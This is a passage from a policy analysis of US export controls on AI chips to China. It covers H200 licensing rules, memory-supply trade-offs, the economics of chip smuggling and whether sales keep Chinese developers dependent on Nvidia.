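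A control on large quantities of chips can also miss dangerous models that need few of them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium enrichment plants, which governments have monitored for decades, but they note that an open-weight model, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied by anyone without repeating the training.

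### A chip sold to one buyer is taken from another

Supporters of controls also argue that if factories cannot make more chips, every chip sold to a Chinese buyer leaves fewer for everyone else. When BIS eased its policy on H200 sales to China in January 2026, it required exporters to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examines whether exporters could meet that condition.

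For chips already in stock, IFP finds only weak evidence of a loss to American customers. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Its combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers turned to newer chips. Demand for renting H200s was still strong, and the median price rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so some American companies might have bought them at $27,000, the price reportedly offered to Chinese customers. Others could reportedly already get them for $17,000 to $19,000.

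New production is a different matter, because the H200 and the B200 use the same type of high-bandwidth memory. An H200 needs six stacks of it and a B200 needs eight. IFP uses these numbers to estimate what the United States would give up if Nvidia made 100,000 H200s for China:

- 100,000 H200s × 6 stacks = 600,000 stacks of memory
- 600,000 stacks ÷ 8 per B200 = 75,000 B200s delayed
- 75,000 × (4,500 ÷ 1,979) = about 170,000 H100e forgone

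China would gain 100,000 H100e, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. The United States would forgo about 1.7 times that much computing power, because a B200 does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per stack of memory as an H200.

This ratio holds only if memory makers cannot increase their output, and IFP describes its figures as the maximum possible trade-off. If the makers meet a share *e* of the Chinese order with added output, the ratio becomes 1.7 × (1 − *e*). It falls to about 1.3 if that share is a quarter, and to 1 if it is about 41%. If added output covers the whole order, American customers lose nothing.

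Fixed supply was a reasonable approximation for 2026. All three major memory makers had sold out for the year, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. Samsung was expanding, but mainly to make the next generation of memory, and IFP did not expect mass production at new SK Hynix and Micron plants before 2027. Nvidia's behaviour also suggests a direct trade-off between Chinese and American orders. In March 2026, while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, it reportedly moved manufacturing capacity from H200s to its newer Vera Rubin chips for American customers. The assumption of fixed supply is less plausible over several years, because Chinese orders could help pay for new factories.

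The ratio also depends on which part is scarce and on what the chips are used for. A B200 contains two large processor dies, and an H200 contains one of roughly the same size. If processor dies were the bottleneck instead of memory, 100,000 H200s would displace about 50,000 B200s, and the ratio would be only about 1.1. For a company that mainly needs memory to run large models, the exchange is nearly even, because the 100,000 H200s would hold 14.1 million gigabytes and the 75,000 B200s 13.5 million.

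Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026. By IFP's method, making them could have displaced up to 187,500 B200s, or about 430,000 H100e, which is more than a fifth of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China and about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the newly made chips were among them, American customers lost that capacity without Chinese developers gaining it.

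Scarcity is a weaker reason to single out China than it may appear. When supply is fixed, a chip sold to a French or Japanese company also leaves one fewer for American buyers. The calculation shows how much a sale reduces supply for other customers, but supporters need a further argument that the Chinese buyer is dangerous.

### Anthropic's interest as a buyer

Anthropic has used the scarcity argument against foreign buyers in general. In its 2025 submission, it asked the government to keep the AI Diffusion Rule, including its limits on how much computing power most countries could import. Anthropic argued that there were too few chips and power-grid components to build data centres in both the United States and other countries in the near term. It also wanted BIS to lower the 1,700-H100 threshold below which buyers in many countries could order without review.

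The same submission says that the computing power available to American laboratories is "constrained by supply". Anthropic rents large numbers of chips, so it could expect more capacity or lower prices if foreign customers bought fewer. Controls also hold back Chinese companies whose models compete with Claude. IFP names Anthropic among the companies that H200 production could affect. If Nvidia secured extra factory capacity at the expense of Google's TPUs, for example, Anthropic might have to wait longer for the TPUs it rents.

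This interest is a reason to check Anthropic's evidence, but it does not make the argument wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic also said it was not advocating a ban on open-weight models as a category, though many of them compete with its products and a ban might have helped its business. It asked governments to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, to stop companies from copying models by training on those models' answers, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

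The argument has supporters in Congress who are not chip buyers. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* records that Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, criticised Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, for lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. The bipartisan bill, meant to protect American customers' access to chips, failed in late 2025. In June 2026 Feith urged senators to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write limits on chip exports into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive sales.

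### Harmless uses and military ones

The main objection to controlling a general-purpose chip is that it blocks harmless work along with dangerous work. A Chinese hospital that wants H100s to read scans, for example, needs the same licence as a weapons laboratory. Sastry and colleagues call cutting off computing power "a blunt instrument". They acknowledge that export controls can hold back useful science, including research that would benefit the countries imposing them, and can make researchers feel targeted because of their background. Most of the work the controls prevent is probably commercial, since so many of the world's AI chips are used to recommend videos, choose advertisements or answer ordinary questions.

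Sastry and colleagues reply that a well-designed control would affect very little computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They would exclude consumer devices and small-scale AI work, and concentrate on training runs that only large companies can afford. They say renting enough capacity for a run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million, but the prices and chip speeds they assumed give about $500 million.

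This answers the worry that governments will end up policing laptops, but it does not help the hospital. American export law is also broader than the policy Sastry and colleagues recommend, because it applies to individual chips as well as large clusters. A Chinese university needs a licence for a single server of eight H100s, although that server would take about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations at its peak rate.

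When critics object that controls cannot separate military from civilian work, supporters answer, as BIS did, that China does not separate them either. Anthropic says that China's armed forces already buy commercial AI systems and have used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. If a company can train a model for ordinary customers and then sell it to the army, exempting civilian chip buyers would help the army too. This argument is more persuasive for chips used for general-purpose models than for chips used only to recommend products or read medical scans.

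Taken far enough, the same reasoning would justify withholding almost any useful technology, since armies also use laptops and lorries. Sastry and colleagues would limit controls on computing power to preventing harms too large for anyone to compensate for, such as catastrophes and serious threats to national security. Supporters of the current rules think that advanced AI in the hands of the Chinese state meets this test. Someone who expects Chinese developers to build mostly ordinary commercial products has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of these rules.

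More selective controls might reduce that cost. Sastry and colleagues suggest chips that communicate at full speed only within an approved group, so a buyer could use them for small jobs but not combine thousands for a large training run. The limit would have to be much stricter than the connection-speed test that BIS dropped in 2023. Another proposal is a chip that stops working, or slows down, when its digital licence expires. Regulators could then withdraw permission after a sale, but a hacker who took control of the mechanism could shut down a data centre. Sastry and colleagues call both ideas speculative.

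## The view that denied buyers will get the chips anyway

Interchangeable hardware can also weaken export controls. If one H100 works as well as another, a denied buyer (a company or country that may not buy controlled chips without a licence) can use one that Nvidia lawfully sold to somebody else. People who hold this view expect a ban to change how the chips reach the buyer and what they cost, but not to stop the buyer from getting them. Some add that better software makes any shortage of chips matter less.

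### Embargoes on oil

The economics behind this view are familiar from oil. In the magazine Regulation (2004), the MIT economist M. A. Adelman argued that the 1973 Arab oil embargo against the United States "never happened, and could not happen". Most oil travels by sea, and a tanker can change its destination. Suppose America buys ten barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, and Europe buys ten from Nigeria. If the Saudis refuse to sell to America, their oil can go to Europe and the Nigerian oil to America. Both customers still get ten barrels a day, and only the shipping costs change.

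Adelman distinguished the embargo from the cuts in output that oil producers made at about the same time. Those cuts were small, but they coincided with a huge rise in the world price. Producers acting together could make oil scarcer for everyone, but they could not single out one customer. By his figures, the United States ended up with slightly less oil than Japan and slightly more than Western Europe, relative to what each normally used. He blamed the queues at American petrol stations on domestic price controls.

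A later embargo had a more mixed result. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and the European Union led a boycott of Russian oil. Kilian, Rapson and Schipper describe how the boycott redirected the world's oil trade and split the market into segments. Russian oil kept flowing, but no longer in the single world market that Adelman described. When a market splits, the same product can sell at two very different prices, as has happened with AI chips.

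### How chips differ from oil

AI chips have far fewer sellers than oil, where other producers can usually fill the gap when one refuses to sell. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, describes a market led by a few American designers, all subject to the same export rules. A denied buyer who wants Nvidia's chips therefore depends on people willing to break those rules.

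Chips are also easier to trace than oil, which gets mixed with oil from other wells in the same tank. Every server has a serial number, and the manufacturer can send someone to inspect it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a broker's $120 million order so large that it triggered an inspection by Nvidia's staff. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled into China. Serial numbers are little help unless someone keeps checking them after the sale, which the export rules do not provide for. According to *5G CATS*, investigators reconstructed the known cases from shipping and payment records months or years later.

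Nvidia has some power over smuggled servers because servers need maintenance. The company provides no service or support for them, but many Chinese buyers accept this, according to TechChannel News' *Despite US curbs, $1b in Nvidia AI chips smuggled into China*. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China that salvage components from dead boards. Such shops can keep individual chips working, but running a cluster of thousands of chips without Nvidia's help is probably much harder.

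Chips differ from oil in one way that favours the denied buyer. An embargoed country burns its oil and soon needs more, but a smuggled chip works for years, so even slow smuggling can build up a large stock.

If chips moved as freely as oil, they would cost little more in Shenzhen than in California. Rental prices roughly fit that pattern in 2024, when renting Nvidia's high-end chips cost less in China than in the United States, according to a Financial Times report cited in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Purchase prices have since diverged widely. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips resold for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price through 2025. Semafor reported that by April 2026 some servers had doubled in price to nearly $1 million as a crackdown made supply scarce. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale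 in China*, found sellers asking up to $3.4 million for a server in November, five to six times the American price.

These are asking prices for different products, so they give only a rough idea of the trend. But a company that pays six times as much per server can buy only a sixth as many with the same budget. The ban then limits its purchases as a heavy tax would, except that the extra money goes to smugglers.

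### When diversion pays

A reseller who cares only about money will divert a chip if:

extra price per chip > chance of being caught × loss if caught

The size of the loss varies. In one case, Fortune (2026) reports, BIS announced a $252 million penalty in February 2026 against Applied Materials for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China, which is twice the value of the goods. If a chip reseller expects a penalty in the same proportion, the chip's lawful price cancels out of the calculation, and what matters is how many times that price a Chinese buyer will pay.

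| Price in China, as a multiple of the lawful price | Extra price, as a multiple of the lawful price | Chance of being caught at which diversion stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | None: it pays even if capture is certain |

Nobody knows a smuggler's chance of being caught. Epoch AI assumes that reporters and investigators have detected about 25% of diverted computing power, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. It based the 25% figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, a smuggler would have roughly broken even when chips sold for 1.5 times the lawful price, and would have made money at twice the lawful price. At five times the lawful price, only a fine of more than 16 times the chip's value would deter the smuggler.

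The calculation leaves out the freight, false paperwork and several middlemen that smugglers have to pay for out of the extra price. It also leaves out the risk of prison for those within reach of American courts, and the risk that an established company could lose its suppliers. But detection does not always lead to punishment, and reselling controlled chips is legal inside China. A broker in Shenzhen may therefore have much less to lose than a server maker in California.

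Enforcement has been small compared with smuggling profits. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers made more from three reported cases in 2024 than BIS spends on enforcement in a year. Fortune counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the 12 months to May 2026. The Applied Materials case, which concerned factory equipment rather than AI chips, accounts for 60% of that.

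When officials shut down one smuggler, chips become scarcer in China and their price rises, so the next smuggler has more to gain. But enforcement still reduces the number of chips that get through, and some buyers will give up or buy less at the higher price.

Supporters of controls also want to make smugglers more likely to be caught. A bipartisan Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of any penalty, Lawfare reports. In a case the size of Applied Materials', an informant would get between $25 million and $76 million, which could make smugglers worry that a colleague will report them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) accepts that a determined smuggler could evade any single check, but argues that evasion gets harder when officials combine several. For example, three independent checks that each caught 20% of diverted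 chips would together catch 49%. They would catch fewer if the same forged document could pass all three, and most of the proposed checks rely to some degree on material from the exporter or owner.

### One per cent of the world's chips

In October 2026 banned B300s turned up in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The bucket is very large, however. If 1% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 reached denied buyers, those buyers would have:

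20,000,000 × 0.01 = 200,000 H100e

One percent of the world's stock is about 200,000 H100e, or about 72% of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI puts at 276,000 H100e in its data on individual sites. In a single cluster running at 40% of peak speed, 200,000 H100e could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a week. Even 10,000 H100e, or 0.05% of the world's stock, could do so within months. A control that keeps 99% of the world's chips with lawful users could still fail to prevent a dangerous model. The actual loss may well be higher than 1%, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025.

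Supporters of controls can reply that 200,000 H100e is small compared with what the largest developers have. It is about an eighth of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 and at most a fifth of Anthropic's, and several Chinese companies would have to share it. Colossus 1 was the world's largest site in February 2025, with 200,000 H100e, but Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, a record-holding site that stopped growing would be an eighth the size of the largest site 21 months later.

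Smuggled chips may also be too scattered for a large training run. Epoch AI cites a New York Times investigation in which one Chinese vendor said customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A company with 300 H100s would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations, even at peak speed.

This second reply is weaker than the first. The largest alleged scheme in Epoch AI's data involved about 80,000 chips, which would make a substantial cluster if they all went to one buyer. Small batches are useful too, because a company can use them for inference and keep its legally bought chips for training.

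### Making do with permitted chips

A denied buyer can also train on chips just weak enough to escape the rules. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that this had already happened. They concluded that the strategy of limiting China's AI by restricting hardware, and the assumption behind it, "have proven unreliable".

Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Gupta and colleagues described how Tencent's engineers made good use of these chips. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its weights for each word. The engineers did much of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format instead of 32-bit, and used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software to spread the model over many chips. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes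 of memory, more than the standard H100.

Gupta and colleagues then tested how much they could learn about the chips from the published code alone. The code called a communications library that works only with Nvidia's products, which ruled out AMD. It also used a number format that Nvidia's older chips do not support and a kind of direct connection that Nvidia disables on gaming cards. This left a handful of recent data-centre chips, including the H20, A100 and H100, and the researchers could not determine from the code which of these had been used. The claim that Tencent used only permitted chips therefore depends on Tencent's own statement.

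The paper also offers evidence that Tencent had restricted chips. Tencent researchers reported using A100s in experiments for an image model, and a team linked to the company used eight H100s for a model that generates video games. This is weak evidence of large-scale smuggling. Chinese companies could buy A100s lawfully before October 2022, and many stockpiled them. Eight H100s fit in one server.

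Gupta and colleagues probably understate how much the rules held Tencent back. They rate the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but to escape the 2023 licence requirement, the H20 had to have less than a third of the H100's total processing performance. Tencent would therefore have needed more than three H20s to match one H100's peak arithmetic speed, although the H20's larger memory made up for some of the difference.

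In two cases, closing one route to AI chips seems to have pushed buyers towards another. The United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and over the next three months smugglers reportedly brought more than $1 billion of other Nvidia chips into China. After the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad, thousands of B300s reportedly went up for sale. The company GPU Mart said the rule had caused a surge in sales, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026).

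The paper's subtitle, *The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls*, has held up less well. If software could cheaply replace the missing hardware, Chinese companies would have little reason to pay five times the American price for a B300 server.

The same evidence counts against part of Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026). It argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because demand is so strong that brokers and resellers will keep finding ways around them, as they have with spyware. The more important reason, in its view, is that progress depends less and less on raw computing power, because developers keep finding more efficient algorithms and cheaper ways to run models. Its example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. Countries can also benefit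 from using small models throughout the economy, without having the largest model or the best chips.

Chatham House concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, so its success shows that a developer can do more with fewer chips, not that it can do without them. Chatham House also describes a growing grey market, whereas demand for smuggled chips should be falling if computing power were becoming less important.

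It proposes instead that governments combine limits on the computing power available for training, restrictions on who can query powerful models and how many queries they can send, and identity checks on cloud customers. A denied buyer would find it harder to get around all three than any one. But the last two apply only where a company or government controls access to the model or the chips, so they would not stop a buyer who runs an open-weight model on smuggled servers.

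## The view that selling chips keeps rivals dependent

Nvidia and some American officials argue that the United States gains more influence by selling chips to its rivals than by withholding them. Engineers can easily move a model from one Nvidia chip to another, but moving it to another company's chips can take months of software work. A Chinese developer that builds on Nvidia's products therefore has a reason to keep buying them.

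### The case for selling

The argument rests mainly on CUDA, the Nvidia programming system that makes it hard for developers to switch to other chips. Nvidia has refined it for nearly two decades and supplies large libraries of ready-made code with it. Supporters of sales hoped to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", a phrase their critics quote in Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*. If that worked, the money Chinese companies spent on AI would help fund improvements to Nvidia's products instead of Huawei's.

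Refusing to sell also protects Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. Huawei can sell a slower chip if its customers cannot buy a faster one, and can spend the revenue on designing its next chip. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In April 2026 he called conceding that market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

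Supporters also cite the revenue from chip sales. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August 2025 that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy" (Fortune, 2025). Huang estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, and revenue on that scale could fund a good deal of research.

Nvidia no longer needs Chinese revenue to fund its research. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. At that rate, an extra $50 billion a year from China would raise its revenue by about 11%. The funding argument would be stronger for a smaller chipmaker, or in a year when customers elsewhere were buying less.

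### Weaker chips for export

Nvidia first kept its Chinese customers by making chips that fell just outside the export rules. Such chips are meant to be a poor substitute for those sold in the United States, so that a company can export them without giving buyers the abilities of the better chips.

| Export chip | Original | What Nvidia cut | What it kept or improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Connections between chips, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second | Arithmetic speed and memory |
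| H800 | H100 | Connections, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, and 64-bit arithmetic | The 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI developers use |
| H20 | H100 | Dense 8-bit speed, from 1,979 to 296 trillion operations a second | Connections at 900 gigabytes a second, and larger, faster memory |

The October 2022 rule did not cover the A800 and H800 because their connections were slower. Slower connections hamper training, but engineers can compensate by arranging the work so that less data has to move. IFP reports that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, and that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s.

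After BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023 and relied on arithmetic, Nvidia kept the H20's connections fast and limited its arithmetic speed instead. The H20's total processing performance is 296 × 8, or 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold that would have put it in the second tier of controlled chips.

BIS's thresholds did not cover memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic in inference. To produce each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second and the standard H100 about 3,350. With a model of 70 billion one-byte weights, the upper limits for a single conversation are:

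- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = about 57 tokens a second
- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = about 48 tokens a second

The H20 is 19% faster here, close to the 20% advantage that IFP gives it for inference. Its low arithmetic speed hardly matters, because each token takes about 140 billion operations and the H20 can perform enough of them for 2,100 tokens a second.

The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can read the weights once and use them to produce a token for every conversation in progress. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous conversations, and the H100 produces more tokens from about 44. This calculation ignores the text of each conversation, which the chip also has to read from memory, so the H20 would stay ahead beyond 44 conversations if they were long. IFP's figure is therefore fair for some kinds of inference but not all.

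Developers also use inference to build new models. Existing models generate training data, and in reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task so that the developer can reward the good ones. IFP argued that the export rules were written when inference played little part in frontier development.

By early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, on top of roughly a million already in China. The new order would have matched only about 195,000 H100s in peak arithmetic, but about 1.5 million for inference limited by memory speed. IFP also thought the order probably broke a separate rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. To comply, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700. Soon after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government had raised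 the same objection, and H20 sales stopped.

The Trump administration reversed course in August 2025 and said Nvidia could sell H20s to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth that quarter if political obstacles eased. It sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift, which summarises company earnings calls. Nvidia said large orders never came because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

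### The January 2026 rule

The administration then offered China a much better chip. The H200 has the full arithmetic speed of an H100, more than six times that of the H20, and faster memory than either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider applications to export it to China case by case, if the exporter meets these conditions:

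- The chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000, and its memory must deliver less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The B200, at 36,000, does not.
- Exports of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The introduction to the rule counts shipments and the legal text counts total processing performance, but for identical chips the two give the same answer.
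- The sale must not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from American users.
- An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States and confirm the chips' performance.
- The buyer must secure its site and screen its own customers. The chips may not go to military users or weapons programmes.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are. A cloud company may not pass model weights trained on the chips to a customer missing from the licence application unless BIS agrees.

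The earlier export rules had allowed the H20 because they did not limit memory speed. IFP had proposed such a limit when it objected to that chip. BIS later added one, but set it high enough to allow a chip better than the H20 in almost every respect.

The 50% cap was also generous. It counted American sales since the chip's launch, so a chip that had been on the market for years had a larger allowance than a new one. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could have bought just under a million H200s. That would be nearly a million H100e, more than half of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. When memory is scarce, making new H200s also takes more capacity from American buyers than it gives China.

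Tang and Tran doubt that American officials could enforce the conditions once the chips were in China. A buyer could move them after delivery or hide the real user behind a shell company. The laboratory test is easier to enforce because it takes place before export, but it can only establish what a chip does, not who will use it. The test also brings chips made in Taiwan through the United States, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff on them.

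BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. A Chinese company could therefore get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, where American inspectors have little access, but could expect a refusal for the same chips in Malaysia. This makes some sense as a way to prevent smuggling through third countries, but less as a way to keep track of the chips.

None of the conditions concerned dependence. Buyers did not have to use CUDA and could spend as much as they liked on Chinese chips. The administration left dependence to the market, though the Chinese government had its own plans for that market.

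### How the H200 sales went

By May 2026, the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, to buy H200s. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. In mid-July an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped.

Beijing was holding up the rest, because China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, according to a report in The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

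ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer. The Chinese government wanted companies to keep most of their allowances in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run the chips. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each on the mainland, while the stock waiting in Hong Kong had reached 600,000.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in late October. That was about 2% of its revenue. In its August forecast, Nvidia had assumed it would sell no data-centre processors to China that quarter. At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, less than a tenth of what the American licences may have allowed. That number also seems to be higher than the reported deliveries to the mainland, so some of the chips Nvidia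 sold may have been among those in Hong Kong.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, Reuters reported. The same day, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. Huang had resigned the week before, and the United States had announced new export rules on the 16th. The timing suggests that political pressure in Washington contributed to the halt, but Beijing's restrictions had already left Nvidia with few deliveries to make.

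### Whether sales create dependence

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Companies are also ordering the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that needs no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of them, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, which would still be more than 150,000 cards.

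This is good evidence that Chinese companies need Nvidia now, but weaker evidence that selling to them will keep them dependent, partly because they are not free to choose their suppliers. The price of an H200 server tripled while hundreds of thousands of H200s sat in Hong Kong, so Chinese policy largely caused the H200 shortage in late 2026. The government was willing to let Chinese companies run short of chips to make them buy from domestic suppliers.

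In February 2026, Tang and Tran found that the decision to sell H200s did "not appear to be altering China’s push to indigenize its AI stack", meaning its effort to make its own chips and software. They cited reports that Beijing approved some foreign purchases only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. In their view, imports could serve as a "temporary bridge" that kept Chinese developers supplied while domestic factories expanded. If so, the sales would help China when it is weakest without giving the United States lasting leverage.

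Their memo appeared a month after the rule, too early to measure the effect of large sales, so it was a judgement about Chinese policy. Later events support that judgement, but they do not show what would have happened if a million H200s had reached Chinese engineers, because China never received that many.

Just Security argues more broadly that companies can break their software dependence even without a political reason to do so. Anthropic trained Claude on Nvidia's chips, then moved most of its work to Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. Google DeepMind also once relied on Nvidia, and now trains its Gemini models on TPUs. China's government is urging developers there to switch, so they should be able to do the same. DeepSeek trains on American chips but is already adapting its software to run finished models on Chinese ones.

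The American examples show that good engineers can overcome dependence on CUDA. But Anthropic and Google had another advanced chip to move to, and TSMC could make it in quantity. Chinese developers have a harder time finding enough good chips, whatever software they use. Anthropic also still needs Nvidia, and in May 2026 it took more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1. Because Anthropic now has several suppliers, Nvidia has less power over it but still makes a large sale.

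Just Security also compares a chip to a generator. A power company can raise its price or cut off a customer, but the maker of a generator cannot control how the owner uses it. An H200 in Shanghai will keep working whatever Washington does next. On this argument, the United States would keep more control by renting out computing power or selling access to American models, because an American company could end either service.

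The comparison slightly understates a chipmaker's influence, because customers want software updates, repairs and newer chips. But that influence builds slowly, and in the meantime a developer can use the chips to train a competing model, as DeepSeek did with the H800.

### The sellers' reply

Supporters of sales can answer that the export controls created Beijing's distrust of American suppliers. Chinese companies bought freely from Nvidia until 2022, and by Huang's figures Nvidia had almost the whole market. Just Security concedes part of this, writing that the controls have undercut Chinese companies' trust in American suppliers. Any company that lost access to the A100, then the H800, then the H20 would look for another supplier, even without pressure from its government.

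This reply is plausible, but it weakens the case for selling now. If Chinese buyers learned from the controls that Washington can cut them off at any time, they will still remember that after a new licence is granted. The administration reopened sales twice, with the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, and both times far fewer chips reached China than it had allowed. China can also restrict imports to protect its own chipmakers, so Huawei might still have a protected market even if the United States removed every export control.

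The conditions attached to sales may add to the distrust. Tang and Tran point out that rules on customer screening and monitoring raise a country's fears of espionage and give it a reason to prefer its own computing power. Under the January rule, Chinese buyers had to describe their security and name their remote users to an American agency. A rule without those requirements might have led to more sales, but it would have done even less to keep the chips from the Chinese military.

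Chinese commentators expect the latest halt to speed up the move to domestic chips. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, said of export controls that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". Global Times is a state-run newspaper, and such comments serve the government's campaign for domestic chips, but they agree with Nvidia's warnings. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute said that CUDA would lose its hold on customers once they could run their models reliably on other chips.

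Chen also thought that, without new shipments, existing H20s and H200s could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for another six to twelve months. Domestic chips can already do many inference tasks, he said, but companies will struggle to train their next flagship models, which will need larger clusters with thousands of chips working together for months. By this account, China now depends on Nvidia mainly for training. Washington can use that dependence by stopping sales, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, but each halt gives Chinese developers more reason to finish switching.

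## How many chips are diverted and whether they can be tracked

A Malaysian cloud company may lawfully buy the same model of server that a denied buyer in Shenzhen may not, so an inspector cannot tell from the machine who was supposed to get it. Exporters and BIS check the buyer before a sale, but for most customers, nobody has to check where the server is a year later.

Many companies may handle a server on its way to the customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers such as Super Micro and Dell. Distributors then supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia is not legally responsible for a later resale unless it knows the reseller plans to divert the chips. A seller that sees warning signs has to ask questions, but it usually knows much more about its own customer than about its customer's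 customers.

A controlled chip found in China was not necessarily smuggled. Chinese companies bought A100s lawfully before October 2022 and H200s under licence in 2026. To tell a smuggled H200 from a licensed one in the same building, an official would need the chip's serial number and a record of which chips the licence covered.

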